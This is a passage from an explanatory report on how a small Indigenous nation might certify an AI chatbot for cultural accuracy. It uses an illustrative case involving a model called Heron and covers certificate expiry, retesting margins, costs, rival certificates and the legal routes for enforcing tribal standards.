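Few customers will read all of this, and Larkfield will want something that fits on a web page, so the agreement allows one short form: "Heron 4.3 met the Sorrel River Nation's standard for museums and schools, in English, until 31 August 2027." Larkfield must link this sentence to the Nation's public register and may not shorten it to "aligned with Sorrel River values".

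### Expiry, withdrawal and new versions

The certificate expires automatically after six months, but it can be withdrawn sooner. If Heron reveals a restricted story, or Larkfield changes the model without notice, the board can suspend the certificate the same day and must give the company a hearing within two weeks. The Nation may also withdraw the certificate for its own reasons, but it must then give 60 days' notice and refund part of the fee. After a withdrawal, Larkfield must remove advertisements that mention the certificate and tell its customers. Printed brochures will still be in circulation, so buyers should rely only on the register.

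Larkfield may well release another model before August. Running the full test for every update would be slow and use up questions. For a minor update, the board could ask 15 new questions, but the margin of error would be about 13 points. A check that small might detect a very large drop, but it could easily miss a fall from 89% to 80%. The board could reasonably rely on it to keep a certificate in force until it expires, but not to renew one.

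A museum can avoid part of this problem with a contract that requires Larkfield to keep supplying Heron 4.3 for the life of the certificate. A teenager using the free version on her phone has no such contract and gets whichever model Larkfield is offering at the time.

### The cost to a small nation

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Coordinator, half a year | $45,000 |
| Question-writing week | $12,000 |
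| Payments to 300 respondents | $15,000 |
| Interviewers | $18,000 |
| Statistician and auditor | $20,000 |
| Lawyer | $10,000 |
| **Building the test** | **$120,000** |
| Panel and computing for one model, two runs | $8,000 |

If Larkfield were the only applicant, its certificate would cost the Nation $128,000. With ten applicants, the total would be $200,000, or $20,000 per certificate. The Nation spends most of the money before any company pays, so it needs a grant or a committed first customer.

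Neighbouring nations could share a lawyer, a statistician and a coordinator through a regional body. The Northwest Tribal Epidemiology Center already offers tribes a common agreement with optional additions, and tells each of them that "Your Tribe's data belongs to you". A shared certification office could work the same way, with each nation keeping its own questions and making its own decision. A nation that cannot afford this could have a few members read a hundred replies and publish the mistakes, which would help developers and members but would not justify a certificate.

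### Developers who refuse access

If Larkfield refuses to take part, the board could still test Heron through an ordinary customer account, using only questions it is willing to let Larkfield see. It could not be sure which version of Heron had answered, so it should publish a dated report instead of a certificate. The board can note in the report that Larkfield declined a full test, but it should not imply that Heron would have failed, since a small company might have declined because of the fee.

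### Several nations and rival certificates

A city museum may hold objects from thirty nations, and a model's good score from one nation is weak evidence of how it would score with the others. Averaging all thirty scores could hide a bad one. If every certificate listed the same items in the same order, the museum could compare them while each nation still set its own standard. The Biocultural Labels include one for material in which several communities have rights, and a certificate for a shared story could likewise carry more than one nation's name.

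The United States has more than 570 federally recognised tribes. If each test cost $20,000, a developer would pay over $11 million to have all of them test one model. A large AI company could afford that, but a start-up building software for museums could not. Public agencies should therefore require certificates only from the nations a product mainly concerns.

Rival certificates are likely too. The family that refused to take part might publish its own opinion of Heron, members in the city might test it differently, and a consultancy might sell a badge for "Indigenous-friendly AI". The Nation needs to object only if one of them claims to act in its name, and a certification mark would help it prove that the claim is false. If two bodies both claim the Nation's authority, a buyer should ask each for its mandate, and should treat the question as open if both mandates are plausible.

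### What makes a developer comply

A contract is the most dependable means of enforcement because it can specify a court, a deadline and a sum of money for each breach. In the United States, signing one can also bring a company under tribal authority. The National Congress of American Indians (2025) holds that tribes may require outsiders to follow tribal law and digital standards, but US courts recognize narrower authority. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that tribes generally cannot regulate non-members on land that non-members own within a reservation, with an exception for those who enter contracts or other consensual relationships with the tribe. A company that signs nothing and has no presence on the reservation is much harder for a tribe to regulate.

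The Native Nations Center for Tribal Policy Research knew of no tribe that had passed a law regulating AI by November 2025, although the Cherokee Nation had signed an AI policy that August (*AI in a Tribal Context*, 2025). Arizona State University's *Tribal Digital Sovereignty Guidebook* (2025) recommends enforceable tribal codes on data privacy and intellectual property. The Sorrel River council could adopt a code that requires a certificate for any chatbot used in its own school or clinic.

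That would be a **procurement rule**, and it wouldn't need a court's cooperation. The Open Sovereignty Lab, which supports tribes on AI and data, is preparing certification requirements for suppliers and data clauses that tribes can add to contracts. But a nation of 4,000 is a small customer, and Larkfield could give up its business. The rule would put much more pressure on Larkfield if the state's museums and school districts also adopted it.

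**Investors** have occasionally succeeded where legal challenges failed. Native American petitioners spent 25 years challenging the trademarks of Washington's American football team, whose name many regarded as a slur, and lost in 2017. In 2020 a group of investors asked three of the team's sponsors, Nike, FedEx and PepsiCo, to cut ties with the team unless it changed its name. The team dropped the name within weeks. Protests against racism that summer also played a part, and an obscure chatbot's mistakes would attract far less attention.

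**Consumer law** applies when a company makes a false claim. If Larkfield kept advertising an expired certificate, the US Federal Trade Commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The Nation could complain to the Commission but could not sue under the same law. It might sue under trademark law, as the Navajo Nation did in 2012 over Urban Outfitters' use of "Navajo" on clothes and accessories. That case took more than four years to settle, and Larkfield might replace Heron several times during a suit of that length. A slogan such as "respects Indigenous cultures" would probably be too vague to prove false.

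**Reputation** matters most to companies whose customers care about the Nation's opinion. A museum that hopes to borrow from Sorrel River families will care if a certificate is withdrawn, but a company that sells Heron as a general office assistant may not.

### Where the law gives no remedy

*Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Sill, 2026) describes a gap between the authority that legal institutions recognise and the control that agencies, researchers, platforms and cloud providers have in practice. Sill looks to tribal law, enforceable agreements and reviewable procedures to close it, and also treats OCAP and CARE as evidence of Indigenous norms that could guide how officials and courts interpret duties. If judges accepted this, a contract's promise to "respect the Nation's protocols" would be clearer.

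The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *Indigenous Data Governance Policy Brief* goes further, calling for a US data standard with Indigenous-led enforcement and rules on consent and stewardship. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and that the best defence against misuse "may well be Māori communities themselves".

For now, a developer can do a good deal of harm without breaking any rule the Nation could enforce. Suppose Larkfield never signs an agreement or mentions the Nation in its advertising, and a museum puts the winter recording online on Heron's advice. Larkfield has broken no contract and made no false claim. Privacy law is unlikely to help, since the elder died long ago and the story belongs to a family rather than a person.

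Copyright may even favour the museum. Jane Anderson, who co-founded Local Contexts, told the Native Nations Institute that she had seen outsiders become the legal owners of photographs, films and sound recordings of Indigenous Peoples. If the collector who recorded the elder left the rights to the museum, the family has no copyright claim over the recording. The family can still ask the museum to take the recording down, and the Nation can publish Heron's advice to warn other museums against following it.
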